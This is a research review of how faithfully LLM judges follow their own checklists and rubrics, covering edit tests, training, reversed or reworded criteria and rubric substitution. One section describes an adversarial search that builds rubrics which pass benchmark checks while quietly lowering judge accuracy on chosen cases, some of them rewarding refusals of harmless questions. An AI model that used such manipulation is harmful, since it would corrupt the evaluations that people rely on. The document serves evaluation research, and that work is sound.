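The twelve models are general instruction-tuned models from the Qwen 3, Llama 3, Falcon 3 and Gemma 2 families, with 1.7 to 235 billion parameters. Somov and colleagues turned off random sampling and, for Qwen, the built-in reasoning mode. The table shows the scores of Qwen-3 8B and the average over all twelve models, calculated from their individual results.

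| Task | Average self-consistency | Average intervention faithfulness | Average joint score | Qwen-3 8B, same three measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.63, 0.71, 0.52 |
| AVeriTeC | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.72, 0.41, 0.31 |
| TabFact | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.28, 0.49, 0.19 |
| CRUXEval | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.55, 0.35, 0.30 |

On RiceChem, Qwen-3 8B's original grade matched its own marks in 63% of cases. In 52% of all cases, its grade after the edit also matched the edited marks. So when its original grade matched its own marks, the model followed the edit about 83% of the time. On AVeriTeC, the corresponding figure is 43%.

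Somov and colleagues summarize each result as the gap between self-consistency and the joint score. Averaged over the models, the gap is 18 percentage points on RiceChem, 24 on AVeriTeC, 7 on TabFact and 24 on CRUXEval. The gap on TabFact is small partly because the models rarely followed even their own queries. Gemma-2 2B has a gap of 2 points there, but its self-consistency is only 0.04, which leaves almost no room for a gap.

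A gap can also arise without any reluctance to follow the edit. Qwen3-235B, the largest model, matched its own marks on RiceChem in 83% of cases and the edited marks in 83% as well. If its mistakes before and after the edit were unrelated, the share of cases with no mistake at all would be

$$0.83\times 0.83\approx 0.69.$$

The model's actual joint score is 0.70, so ordinary counting slips could account for its entire 13-point gap. A drop from self-consistency to intervention faithfulness is better evidence that a model resists edits, and this model shows no such drop on RiceChem.

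### Where the input already contains the answer

Larger models tend to follow edited marks more often on RiceChem, but the pattern differs on tasks that a model can solve without its checklist. The next table shows intervention faithfulness for the two model families with the widest range of sizes.

| Model | RiceChem | TabFact | AVeriTeC | CRUXEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.73 | 0.26 |
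| Qwen-3 4B | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-3 14B | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.27 |
| Qwen-3 32B | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.47 |

A RiceChem grade depends on which items the checklist contains, so a judge can't easily infer it from the student's answer alone. Without a checklist, the models gave the correct grade only 27% of the time on average. With one, the last step is to count the items marked True. Larger models count more accurately, and ignoring the marks would do little to improve their grading.

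A Python function, by contrast, fully determines its own output. One of the study's examples adds 1 to a number, stores the result as $y$ and returns $2y$. For an input of 3, $y$ is 4 and the output is 8. If the experimenter changes the listed value of $y$ to 7, a model that relies on the list should answer 14, while a model that runs the function itself will still answer 8. Qwen3-235B predicts outputs best of the twelve models, with 71% accuracy, but after an edit it gave the implied output only 17% of the time. An earlier arithmetic experiment by Gao (2023) found something similar. It shifted a number in a model's working by up to 3, and some GPT models still reached the correct answer, according to the *LessWrong* post *post hoc reasoning in chain of thought*.

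In fact-checking, a model can also judge a claim directly, without using a checklist. On AVeriTeC, the models were right 82% of the time when they gave a verdict without filling in a checklist. For the eleven models that Somov and colleagues ran both ways, accuracy fell to 61% with the checklist. A model that disregards the checklist on this task may be relying on its direct judgment of the claim, which is more accurate.

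Size alone doesn't explain the results, however. Larger Llama models followed edits more often on all four tasks, and Llama-3.1 70B has the highest CRUXEval score of the twelve models. Only the Qwen models followed edits less often as size increased, and their decline was uneven.

The worst AVeriTeC result, from Qwen3-235B, may also be unreliable. The model has a self-consistency of 0.45 and a joint score of 0.10. With only two possible verdicts, random guessing would be right about half the time, but this model was right in 40% of cases, and in 4% and then 0% when Somov and colleagues strengthened the instructions. It probably often failed to give a verdict in the expected format, which their pattern-matching program would have missed. Qwen-3 14B and 32B are safer evidence because they show no comparable sign of formatting trouble. After the edit, their agreement with the checklist fell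 from 0.86 to 0.57 and from 0.85 to 0.60, respectively.

### Why corrections worked less well

Most of the models followed corrections to the checklist less reliably than edits that introduced an error. The difference was largest on RiceChem and TabFact, smaller on CRUXEval, and smallest on AVeriTeC. This matters because a teacher who edits a judge's checklist will usually want to fix a mistake.

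Somov and colleagues observe that an edit changes a right answer more easily than it fixes a wrong one. This is surprising if models ignore edits because the edits are false. A model that checks the marks against the input should reject a counterfactual edit, which contradicts the input, and accept a correction, which makes the marks match it. Their design does not isolate the reason for the difference.

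One likely reason is that counterfactual edits went to cases in which the model had filled in everything correctly, while corrections went to cases in which it had made a mistake, which are probably harder. A model that can write a correct TabFact query probably understands the query language well enough to work out an altered one, but a model that wrote a wrong query may not be able to work out the official one either. On RiceChem, the judge may have misread an unclear student answer, and the same misreading can affect the grade again after the correction.

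The edits also differ in size. A counterfactual edit on the silicon question changed one mark, while a correction changes every mark the judge got wrong. A correction may still leave the predicted grade unchanged, because two wrong marks can cancel out. A judge that ignores the edit then passes the test, so including such cases in the results makes corrections look more effective than they are.

A fairer comparison would use only checklists with mistakes and flip one mark in each, either towards the official answer or away from it. If the difference disappeared, the difficulty of the cases would explain it. The difference matters for interpreting the RiceChem scores because they combine both kinds of edit. Qwen-3 4B gave the correct grade in 33% of cases and contradicted its own marks in 8%. A correct checklist leads to a correct grade unless the judge contradicts it, so at most about 41%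 of its checklists can have been entirely correct, and most of the edits must have been corrections.

### Computation or bypass

When a verdict does not follow the edited marks, the model may have been unable to work out what they implied, or it may have taken its answer straight from the input. Somov and colleagues tried to separate these explanations with their tool for calculating a grade from the model's list of marks. The other tasks had equivalent tools, to which the model passed its query on TabFact and its list of values on CRUXEval.

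The study reports this experiment for eight models, and in most combinations of model and task the gap fell below 3 points. On RiceChem, the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters ended with gaps of at most 2 points. Two smaller models still had large gaps with the tool. Gemma-2 2B's was 26 points and Falcon-3 3B's was 18, the same as its gap without the tool in the main results. The original gaps are less certain, since Qwen-3 8B's on AVeriTeC is given as 63 points in the discussion of the tool but 41 in the main results. The study reports only gaps for this experiment, and a gap can be small because a model is rarely self-consistent in the first place, as happened on TabFact.

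Somov and colleagues describe the gap as largely computational, but they also conclude that the larger Qwen models were actively bypassing the list of values on CRUXEval. Because the tool produces the verdict as well as doing the computation, it can't by itself show which explanation is right. Other results in the study help more, and the answer seems to depend on the task.

On RiceChem, computation errors are the better explanation. The larger models followed edited marks about as often as their own, as expected if they relied on the marks both times and sometimes miscounted. Accuracy also barely changed when the tool did the computation, going from 28% to 29%. It should have dropped if the judges had been reaching correct grades without relying on their marks.

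Accuracy on CRUXEval did drop, from 40% to 30%, so the models had apparently been predicting correct outputs that their own lists did not imply. Some of the loss may come from badly formatted tool calls, since the model had to write the whole list on a single line. But the Python example supports the first explanation. A model that can run the entire function can presumably double 7, so if it answers 8, it has probably not used the edited value.

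The TabFact results are direct evidence of a second route to the answer. Llama-3.1 70B gave the right answer for 68% of the statements, but its answer agreed with its own query for only 47%. So for at least 21% of the statements, it was right without following the query, either because it read the table directly or guessed correctly between two options.

AVeriTeC is harder to interpret. Stronger instructions to trust the checklist raised Qwen-3 32B's intervention faithfulness from 0.60 to 0.84. Instructions do not make the questions easier to combine, so the model must have been able to follow many of the edits it had ignored. The printed instructions also do not specify how the answers combine into a verdict, and a "yes" could support one claim and count against another, depending on the question. A model could try to infer the rule from the worked examples in the prompt, but the tool has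 the rule built in. Some of the failures that disappeared with the tool may therefore have come from not knowing the rule.

### Instructions and training

Stronger instructions had uneven effects elsewhere. On RiceChem, they raised the joint score of Qwen-3 8B from 0.52 to 0.63 and that of Qwen3-235B from 0.70 to 0.86, but lowered Llama-3.1 8B's from 0.27 to 0.17. On AVeriTeC, Qwen-3 8B dropped from 0.31 to 0.21, while the 32B version rose from 0.50 to 0.76. On CRUXEval, Qwen-3 8B stayed at 0.30 with every prompt. Somov and colleagues call the gains limited, which is fair for the two 8B models they highlight but understates the improvement in several larger ones.

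They also trained those two models to follow edits. Direct Preference Optimization is a method that shows a model pairs of responses and makes the better one of each pair more likely. Here, the better response followed the edited text and the worse one kept the original answer. These are the results for Qwen-3 8B:

| Task | Accuracy | Self-consistency | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 0.30 → 0.30 | 0.63 → 0.86 | 0.52 → 0.73 |
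| AVeriTeC | 0.63 → 0.92 | 0.72 → 0.93 | 0.31 → 0.29 |
| TabFact | 0.46 → 0.79 | 0.28 → 0.33 | 0.19 → 0.26 |
| CRUXEval | 0.46 → 0.59 | 0.55 → 0.60 | 0.30 → 0.37 |

Most of the rise from 0.52 to 0.73 on RiceChem comes from better agreement with unedited marks, rather than greater responsiveness to edits. Among the self-consistent cases, the share that followed the edit rose only from 83% to 85%. The training seems mainly to have taught the judge to add up the marks on its checklist.

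On AVeriTeC the training did almost the opposite of what its designers wanted. The model became far more accurate, and its verdicts agreed with its own checklists 93% of the time, but it followed both its own and the edited answers in only 29% of cases. A reader of its output would see correct verdicts with matching checklists and have little reason to suspect that editing a checklist usually doesn't change the verdict. Repeating the training three times gave nearly identical results for this model. Llama-3.1 8B gained less on RiceChem, where its joint score rose from 0.27 to 0.29. On CRUXEval its score rose from 0.22 to 0.34, but the improvement varied widely between runs.

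### Calculating the verdict in code

Developers can avoid the last step altogether by letting a program calculate every verdict from the marks. ReVeR, the system described in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, does this with two 4-billion-parameter models. One writes a rubric from the instruction alone, and the other marks each response separately. The rubric contains hard rules, which a response either meets or fails, and principles, which the judge marks from 0 to 100. With $h$ for the number of hard rules that the response meets and $\bar p$ for its average mark on the principles, the score is

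$$S=h+\frac{\bar p}{101}.$$

The second term is always below 1, so meeting one more hard rule outweighs any difference in the principles.

In one printed example, the user asks for a college recommendation in which the letter "p" appears at least 15 times. Response A contains 16 and response B contains 13. The judge runs a short program to count them, and its total scores are 3.10 for A and 2.00 for B. Rubric-ARM, a competing judge, has the same rule but only reads the responses. It prefers B in all three repeats, whichever response comes first.

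Changing a hard-rule mark in ReVeR changes the total by exactly 1, so an edit test on the marks would only check the program that computes the total. It would not test the earlier step from the criteria to the marks, where a general impression of the response could still decide every mark, as in SIGMA.

This step would be easy to test with rules that a program can check. Suppose an experimenter reverses the rule so that the letter must appear fewer than 15 times. Response A now fails and B passes, and if nothing else changes, the totals become 2.10 and 3.00, so the predicted verdict is B. Nobody has to mark the responses again because the counts are already known. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* reports no such edit. For principles such as clarity, the prediction would again need marks from outside the run.

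The principles deserve closer testing than the hard rules because they carry less information about which response people prefer. In about 41% of pairs, the responses tied on the hard rules. In those pairs, the principle marks favoured the preferred response only 58 to 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The study also trained ReVeR's rubric writer further, rewarding it whenever a fixed judge using its rubric scored the preferred response higher. The rubrics became less like those experts had written for the same prompts. A measure of overlap, which combines how many expert criteria a rubric covers with how many of its own criteria match an expert's, fell from 32.1 to 27.0 on chat prompts and from 46.3 to 38.1 on instruction-following prompts. The rubrics often lost explicit requirements, such as writing entirely in Spanish, and gained general qualities, such as accuracy. But judging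 accuracy hardly changed, from 52.7% to 52.3% on the chat prompts and from 61.0% to 62.1% on the instruction-following prompts.

Such a result could mean that the marks depend only loosely on the wording of the criteria. Another explanation, given in the study, is that graded principles produced fewer ties than hard rules but decided pairs less accurately, and the two effects cancelled out. Editing the criteria while keeping the judge and the responses the same would help distinguish these explanations.

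### Fixing the evidence before the scores

Another approach is to make the judge commit to its evidence before it states a preference. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, call their version Proof-Before-Preference. The judge first writes notes on the accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency of two summaries, quoting the passages that support each note. It must not change these notes afterwards. Using only the notes, it then scores each summary from 0 to 5 on every criterion and adds up the scores to reach a verdict. The prompt supplies the four criteria, so this doesn't test a self-written rubric either.

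Tapwal and colleagues left the notes unedited and instead gave the summaries source labels that should not affect the verdict. In each pair, one language model had paraphrased the same content twice, but one summary was labelled as the work of a language model and the other as the work of an older extractive system. They compared the protocol with a plain request for a verdict and with a prompt that only told the judge to consider the four criteria. The judges were five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and each judged 1,000 pairs.

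With the criteria prompt, Gemma-2 9B returned 840 ties when the summaries had no labels. Adding labels reduced the ties to 215, and 680 verdicts favoured the summary labelled as a language model's. Under Proof-Before-Preference, ties fell only from 937 to 925. When Tapwal and colleagues padded one summary with redundant text, 9 to 14% of verdicts shifted towards the longer summary under the criteria prompt, compared with 4 to 11% under the plain request and at most 2% under Proof-Before-Preference. Asking a judge to think in terms of criteria evidently doesn't stop it from rewarding length.

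It is less clear that the meaning of the labels changed the verdicts. When Tapwal and colleagues swapped the labels, Gemma, given the criteria prompt, still favoured the same candidate by 683 to 107. If it had been following the labels, its preference should have reversed. The presence of labels alone may have affected its verdicts.

The protocol's stability is partly due to its many ties. Without labels, the five judges declared a tie in 82 to 94% of cases. That was usually reasonable, since two people who compared 100 of the pairs called 94 and 92 of them ties. But a judge that nearly always declares a tie will be hard to influence, whether or not it uses its notes. Pairs with a clear difference in quality would be a stronger test. The study also gives no margins of error.

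The protocol prevents the judge from rewriting its notes to suit a preference, but not from ignoring them. The printed prompt contains the document, both summaries and their labels, along with the instruction to use only the notes. The judge can still base its scores on the summaries, and because it adds up the scores itself, it can also give a verdict that contradicts them. An experimenter could test both the scoring and the verdict by swapping the two summaries' notes before the judge gives its scores. If the judge relies on its notes, the scores would swap too, and the verdict would reverse unless it had been a tie.

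## Reversing and rewording criteria written by people

Several studies have edited the criteria instead of the marks, usually in rubrics written by people or supplied by the experimenters with the prompt. These studies show how far judges follow criteria from someone else, and any result for self-written rubrics would have to be compared with theirs.

### When a criterion is reversed

HealthBench is an OpenAI benchmark of medical conversations, each with criteria that clinicians wrote for that case. Bagaria and colleagues sampled 1,000 of these conversations, with responses from Gemma-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen2.5-7B judged whether each response met a criterion. Mistral-7B then rewrote the criterion to ask for the opposite. After the experimenters checked the new version by hand, Qwen2.5-7B judged the same response against it.

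The judge gave the opposite mark in 16.8% of cases for Gemma's responses and 32.2% for Llama's.

| Marks for the criterion and its reversal | Gemma's responses | Llama's responses |
|---|---|---|
| One met, the other not met | 168 | 322 |
| Neither met | 824 | 646 |
| Both met | 8 | 31 |

Most of the unchanged marks were "not met" both times, and some of those may be correct. For example, one criterion requires a standard second-line drug for blood pressure and a correct starting dose. If the reversed version required an incorrect dose, a response that mentioned no dose would fail both versions. Bagaria and colleagues expected every mark to change, so their percentages probably understate how responsive the judge was.

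The cases in which the judge marked both versions as met are harder to excuse, because a response can't satisfy a requirement and its opposite. Chance gives a useful comparison. For Gemma's responses, the judge marked one version as met in 13.3% of cases and the other in 5.1%. If the two marks had nothing to do with each other, they would differ in

$$0.133\times 0.949+0.051\times 0.867\approx 17.0\%$$

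of cases, and the judge would mark both as met about 7 times in 1,000. The actual figures are 16.8% and 8. For Llama's responses, chance predicts 32.7% and about 29 cases, against an actual 32.2% and 31. The flip rates are therefore about what a judge would produce if reversing a criterion had no systematic effect on its mark. The rate is higher for Llama's responses because the judge marked more criteria as met there, which leaves more room for the two marks to differ. A general impression of each response could still hide a small effect of the reversal, since it would pull both marks in the same direction.

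Bagaria and colleagues also kept the criterion fixed and changed the response. Mistral-7B wrote one response to meet the criterion and another to violate it, which gave 493 usable pairs. The judge marked both responses correctly in 37.7% of pairs, gave them the same mark in 44.4%, and marked both incorrectly in 17.8%. It passed 59% of the responses written to meet the criterion and 40% of those written to violate it. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), a set of tests for language-model judges, includes a rewritten response that violates the rubric as a basic check of whether a judge can tell different outputs apart.

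In the first experiment, a judge that failed to follow a reversed criterion may have treated the reversal as a mistake and applied the sensible version instead. That can't explain the second result. The clinicians' criterion was still in place, and the judge still often failed to connect it with the response. The judge passed about half of the responses, so it wasn't simply marking everything as not met. This points to a general weakness at applying criteria, though neglect of the rubric may have contributed, since a judge that rates overall quality would also struggle to distinguish two responses that differ mainly in one requirement. If a judge can barely apply the original criterion, its verdicts under a reversed one are weak evidence of whether it would follow a criterion it understood.

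The study has other limitations. The judge is a small model from an older generation. Mistral-7B, also small, wrote both the reversals and the paired responses, and the study gives no error rate for the manual checks. The models also used random sampling, so some marks may have changed by chance, and without repeat runs, it is unclear how many.

### When only the wording or numbering changes

An edit that leaves the meaning alone tests the opposite failure. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, reversed the numbering of rubric levels, so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant very poor, while the criteria stayed the same. A judge that follows the descriptions will write 1 where it used to write 5, and subtracting the new score from 6 recovers the old one. Kim and colleagues then compared two rates of exact agreement:

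$$\Delta=A_{\text{floor}}-A_{\text{flip}}.$$

$A_{\text{floor}}$ is the agreement between two runs with the normal scale, and $A_{\text{flip}}$ is the agreement between a run with the normal scale and a run with the reversed scale, after the reversed scores are converted back. Subtracting $A_{\text{flip}}$ from $A_{\text{floor}}$ gives the disagreement beyond what the judge shows when it repeats a run with the same scale.

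They tested seven judges on five benchmarks. Of the 35 combinations, 34 had a positive difference and 30 exceeded 2 percentage points, the study's threshold for practical importance. On SummEval (1,600 summaries), Gemma-4-31B reproduced its own scores 97.7% of the time, but only 80.8% of the time when they reversed the scale. GPT-5.4's agreement with itself fell from 86.2% to 81.9%. Without the correction for noise, the two judges would look almost equally reliable, although reversing the scale affected Gemma about four times as much. Larger models weren't reliably better. The 122-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 had a bigger difference than the 27-billion one on four of the five benchmarks.

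Exact agreement counts a shift from 5 to 4 the same as a shift from 5 to 1. Most of the shifts were probably small, because Gemma's rankings of the summarization systems under the two scales had a correlation of 0.96, which would be impossible if it had often read the reversed scale backwards. For six of the seven judges, the difference on SummEval was smallest for factual consistency, which a judge can check against the source document, and largest for coherence or relevance. Kim and colleagues hypothesize that criteria are less sensitive to such changes when a judge can check them against something external.

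Other studies find that ordinary rewording also matters. *JudgeSense* (2026) reworded the request to the judge and compared the resulting agreement with each judge's agreement with itself. Across 25 judges, rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, by 0.181 on a task with ordered scores and by 0.057 on the next most affected task. In *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026), paraphrasing a rubric or reversing the order of its criteria changed GPT-4o-mini's scores more when the scoring method used the rubric's text directly than when it first converted the rubric into a fixed specification.

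*Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (Ding, Pang and colleagues, 2026) describes Rubric-Induced Preference Drift, in which a judge with an edited rubric does as well as before on a benchmark but is less accurate on a different set of cases, the target. The largest drop in target accuracy was 27.9 percentage points.

These rubrics came from a search that started with a rubric written by people and used Qwen3-14B as the judge. A second model, DeepSeek-V3, revised the rubric to correct cases that the judge had supposedly got wrong. The benchmark cases were real errors, but the target cases were ones the judge had got right, with the labels reversed, so revisions meant to improve the rubric made it worse. The search kept only rubrics that did at least as well as the original on a sample of the benchmark, then chose the one with the lowest accuracy on a sample of the target.

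The table compares the judge's accuracy on the target under four rubrics. The first two settings are about helpfulness and the last two about harmlessness.

| Setting | Original rubric | Rewritten without feedback | Tuned on the benchmark only | Chosen by the harmful search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra-Real | 61.9% | 57.2% | 60.4% | 52.4% |
| Ultra-Creative | 59.1% | 56.2% | 58.2% | 54.5% |
| SafeRLHF-RMB | 82.6% | 80.2% | 85.0% | 54.7% |
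| Anthropic-SafeRLHF | 69.8% | 67.7% | 65.1% | 62.7% |

The 27.9-point drop was the largest in four settings, and producing it took a deliberate search. Rewriting without feedback caused drops of 2 to 5 points, which better indicate how much a developer might lose by accident.

The paper and *When Rubrics Backfire*, a version of the work on the website of the machine-learning conference ICLR, both call such edits "criterion-preserving". But the printed examples change what the rubric rewards. One new rubric favours shorter answers, and the judge switches its preference to a minimal reply that leaves out useful information. Under another, not engaging counts as the safest course, so refusals win even when the question is harmless. Ding and colleagues attribute the drift to a change in how much weight each criterion carries. Reviewers who compared the old and new rubrics without knowing which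 was which generally preferred the new ones, so confusing text probably didn't cause the drift.

A judge that followed these rubrics perfectly would change its verdicts too. Since each verdict is a choice between two responses, a net loss of 27.9 points means that at least 27.9% of verdicts changed. The same rubric reduced the accuracy of Gemma-3-27B from 82.2% to 60.5% and that of DeepSeek-V3 from 73.1% to 54.3%, although the search had used neither as a judge. If Qwen had merely reacted to an odd phrase, the other models' accuracy would probably not have fallen as well. The experiment is therefore better evidence that judges follow supplied rubrics, including bad ones, than that rewording disrupts their judgments. It can't be used to calculate intervention faithfulness, because nobody worked out which verdict each new rubric required.

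### Both kinds of edit on the same cases

In *When Accuracy Hides Path Dependence*, Uyar tested reversals and paraphrases together. Each case has a base criterion, two paraphrases that require the same verdict, and a counterfactual criterion that requires the opposite one. Uyar, an independent researcher, published the study on a personal website, and there is no sign of a peer-reviewed version. A program built the criteria from Wikidata, a public database of facts, so they are simpler than the standards a clinician would write.

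One test, QA-Key, gives the judge an official answer to a factual question and asks which of two answers matches it. The counterfactual version names the other answer as official. The second test, BioRubric, presents two short, true biographies of the same person that differ in one fact. In one case, the first biography says that Loretta Graziano Breuning worked in the field of happiness and the second says management. The rubric gives one of these facts more weight, and the counterfactual rubric gives more weight to the other. Because both biographies are true, which one should win depends only on the rubric.

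Each test had 600 cases. The table's middle two columns cover only the cases where the judge got the base version right.

| Test and judge | Right on base | Still right after reversal | Still right after both paraphrases | Right on all four versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QA-Key, Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 98.5% | 99.8% | 98.3% |
| QA-Key, Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 97.2% | 100% | 97.2% |
| BioRubric, Qwen2.5-14B | 78.3% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 49.8% |
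| BioRubric, Llama-3.1-8B | 72.7% | 42.9% | 77.5% | 21.7% |

These figures provide the paraphrase baseline that the HealthBench experiment lacks. On BioRubric, Qwen followed 74% of the reversals and went wrong on at least one paraphrase in about 10% of cases. Even if a single paraphrase had caused all of those errors, Qwen would have followed reversals about 64 percentage points more often than it went wrong on that paraphrase. For Llama, the same calculation gives about 20 points. Both judges therefore responded to the meaning of the rubric, but Llama did so far less. Both also failed more often on reversals than on paraphrases.

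Much of Llama's trouble came from its preference for the first biography, which it chose 92% of the time. Uyar showed each pair in both orders and averaged each candidate's log-probability across the two, which cancelled most of this preference and allowed the rubric's weaker influence to determine the verdict. When the prompt told the judge to follow the criterion strictly, Llama chose the first biography 99% of the time and its base accuracy fell to 57.7%. The same prompt helped Qwen, which got all four versions right in 67.0% of cases, up from 49.8%.

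Position doesn't explain the whole drop in accuracy. In the 184 BioRubric cases where the order never changed Qwen's choice, the share it got right on all four versions was 22 points below its base accuracy, compared with 29 points across all cases. On QA-Key, Qwen chose the dobra as the currency of São Tomé and Príncipe regardless of order, even when the official answer named the Eastern Caribbean dollar. The dobra is the true answer, so Qwen may have relied on its own knowledge instead of the criterion.

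Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) ran a similar test on newer judges in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* They gave judges a record of an AI agent's actions and a written safety policy, and asked whether the agent had behaved safely. Some rewrites of the policy changed only sentence structure, vocabulary or the position of exceptions. Three annotators checked that these kept the original's force, scope, exceptions, burden of proof, default rule and threshold. Another pair of policies covered the same risks but differed in strictness, with phrases such as "must not" in one and "should avoid" in the other.

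Moving from the strict policy to the lenient one changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts for GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. Almost all of these changes were from unsafe to safe, as they should have been. Equivalent rewrites changed at most 9.1% of verdicts beyond the rate at which verdicts changed on a repeat run. Of these rewrites, moving the exceptions changed the most verdicts for three of the four judges.

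Weng and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that the judges react to real and cosmetic changes with comparable strength and can't tell them apart. The smallest effect of a change in strictness is more than three times the largest excess from rewording, although the effect of strictness still includes ordinary noise. GPT-5.6 Sol, a larger judge they tested separately, had no excess changes after equivalent rewrites. They point out that 31% of its changes were still unreasonable, meaning that those changes followed an equivalent rewrite of a case that was clear to human annotators. But this is a share of the changes, not of all verdicts, so a few random slips can produce a high share in a judge that rarely changes its verdict.

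Even if verdicts almost always move in the expected direction, that also doesn't prove that the right ones changed, because a judge that simply became more permissive whenever the policy sounded softer would pass the same test. The cases came from the safety records of ASSEBench, a benchmark for agent safety, where each record has both a strict and a lenient human label. Experimenters could therefore check whether verdicts changed where the two labels differ and stayed the same elsewhere.

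These judges seem far more responsive to supplied criteria than Qwen2.5-7B was on HealthBench. The comparison is loose because making a whole policy more lenient is a different edit from reversing one medical criterion. Nobody has yet published a test of the HealthBench reversals that uses one of these newer judges and a paraphrase baseline.

### Ignoring the meaning and reacting to the wording

The same judge can ignore a reversal in one case and change its verdict after a paraphrase in another. Suppose its choice between responses A and B depends on a total,

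$$z=p+c+w,$$

where $p$ is its preference between the responses apart from the criterion, $c$ is the effect of what the criterion means and $w$ is the effect of how it is worded. The judge chooses A when $z$ is above zero and B when it is below. Let $c$ be 1 for a criterion that favours A and −1 for its reversal, and let $w$ vary between −0.5 and 0.5. All of these numbers are invented.

If the judge strongly prefers A, with $p=3$ and $w=0$, the total is 4 under the original criterion and 2 under the reversal. The judge chooses A both times and appears to ignore the criterion. If it leans slightly towards B, with $p=-0.8$, the original criterion gives a total of 0.2 and the judge chooses A. A paraphrase with $w=-0.4$ lowers the total to −0.2, and the judge switches to B although the meaning is the same. The criterion has the same influence in both cases, but the judge was closer to switching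 in the second.

Uyar's results are consistent with this. Both kinds of failure were common in BioRubric, where the candidates are close, and almost disappeared in QA-Key, where the official answer plainly matches one candidate. For Llama, the preference $p$ was mostly for whichever biography came first, so $p$ doesn't have to concern quality.

The two failures also need different remedies. Averaging over several paraphrases reduces the effect of wording, because the values of $w$ partly cancel out, but it does not change $p$. A developer could make a judge very stable this way without making it more likely to follow a reversed criterion.

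A judge may also respond more to individual words than to a criterion's overall meaning. Adding "not" can be enough to reverse a criterion, while a paraphrase can replace nearly every word. Bagaria and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the judge's marks from the criterion alone. Its balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on met and unmet criteria, was between 0.80 and 0.88, compared with 0.50 for guessing. Words such as "fail" and "not" were more common in criteria that the judge marked as unmet. This doesn't prove that the words caused the marks, because some criteria really are harder to meet, so even a perfect judge's marks would be partly predictable. Comparing the judge's marks on a reversal that changes one word and a reversal that is entirely reworded would directly test whether it responds to individual words.

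Kim and colleagues' reversed scale produces both failures at once. A judge that keeps giving a response a 5, even though 5 now means "very poor", has ignored the new definition. When the experimenter converts the scores back to the original scale, the same habit appears as a change in grade caused only by the numbering.

### The same criterion among other criteria

A judge can also apply an unchanged criterion differently when the criteria around it change. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 57 rules simplified from the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. Six judges, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, decided whether conversations broke each rule. They judged once with all 57 rules in view and once with a separate call for each rule, which showed only that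 rule, the general rules and any other rules it mentioned.

Across 500 conversations, between 65% and 79% of the rules, depending on the judge, had a significantly different violation rate when the judge saw each rule separately than when it saw the full set. In almost all of these cases, the judge was more lenient with the full set. In one conversation, an assistant told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke the rule against giving regulated advice when it saw that rule separately, but found no violation when it saw the full set.

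Checking the judges' text for self-consistency would not have revealed the problem. When the judges had to mark every rule before giving an overall verdict, the verdict agreed almost perfectly with those marks. It disagreed with the marks from separate calls in roughly 10 to 30% of conversations with two rules and 40 to 80% with all 57. Some of that increase is to be expected, because a single violation counts as a violation of the whole set. If a judge wrongly reported a violation in just 1% of separate calls, independent errors would affect

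$$1-0.99^{57}\approx 44\%$$

of conversations. The comparison of individual rules doesn't have this problem, so it is the stronger evidence that the surrounding rules matter.

This makes it harder to predict the verdict after a deletion, because the prediction usually assumes that the marks for the remaining criteria stay the same. If the judge marks those criteria more strictly once the rubric is shorter, its verdict may differ from the prediction even though it used every criterion it had. The experimenter can detect this by having the judge mark the remaining criteria again and comparing the new marks with the old.

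The HealthBench judge marked one criterion at a time, while RM-R1 applies several together. This difference could also distort a comparison between human-written and self-written rubrics.

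## Replacing or removing the whole rubric

Several studies have given a judge the same responses with different rubrics, or with no rubric, and compared how often it chose correctly. Their results are good evidence of how good each rubric was but weaker evidence of whether the judge used it, because a judge can reach the same accuracy with very different sets of verdicts.

### A judge's own rubric and one written by people

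Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 1,147 pairs of responses from existing preference datasets for *RubricBench*, each with a human label for the better response. For every prompt, annotators wrote two to ten yes-or-no criteria without seeing the responses. The judges also wrote their rubrics from the prompt alone, so neither they nor the annotators could pick criteria to suit a response they already preferred, as RM-R1 and DeepSeek-GRM can.

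Here is how often two of the judges agreed with the human label.

| Judge | No rubric | Self-written rubric | Human-written rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |

Across the seven judges in this comparison, a self-written rubric raised accuracy by 1.6 to 19.0 points over no rubric. Replacing it with a human-written rubric raised accuracy by another 22.1 to 28.3 points.

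DeepSeek's 38.8% is well below the 50% expected from random guessing. Zhang and colleagues deliberately kept pairs that mislead judges. A pair could qualify if the prompt made several demands at once, some of them unstated; if the worse response looked better because it was at least 1.5 times as long, had neater formatting or sounded more confident; or if other judge models made at least two kinds of reasoning error when evaluating the pair. For example, if the worse response were longer in 70% of pairs, a judge that always picked the longer response would be right only 30% of the time. The 32-billion-parameter version of RM-R1, which normally writes its own rubric for chat tasks, scored 38.9% on the chat pairs, so writing criteria did not prevent it from scoring below chance.

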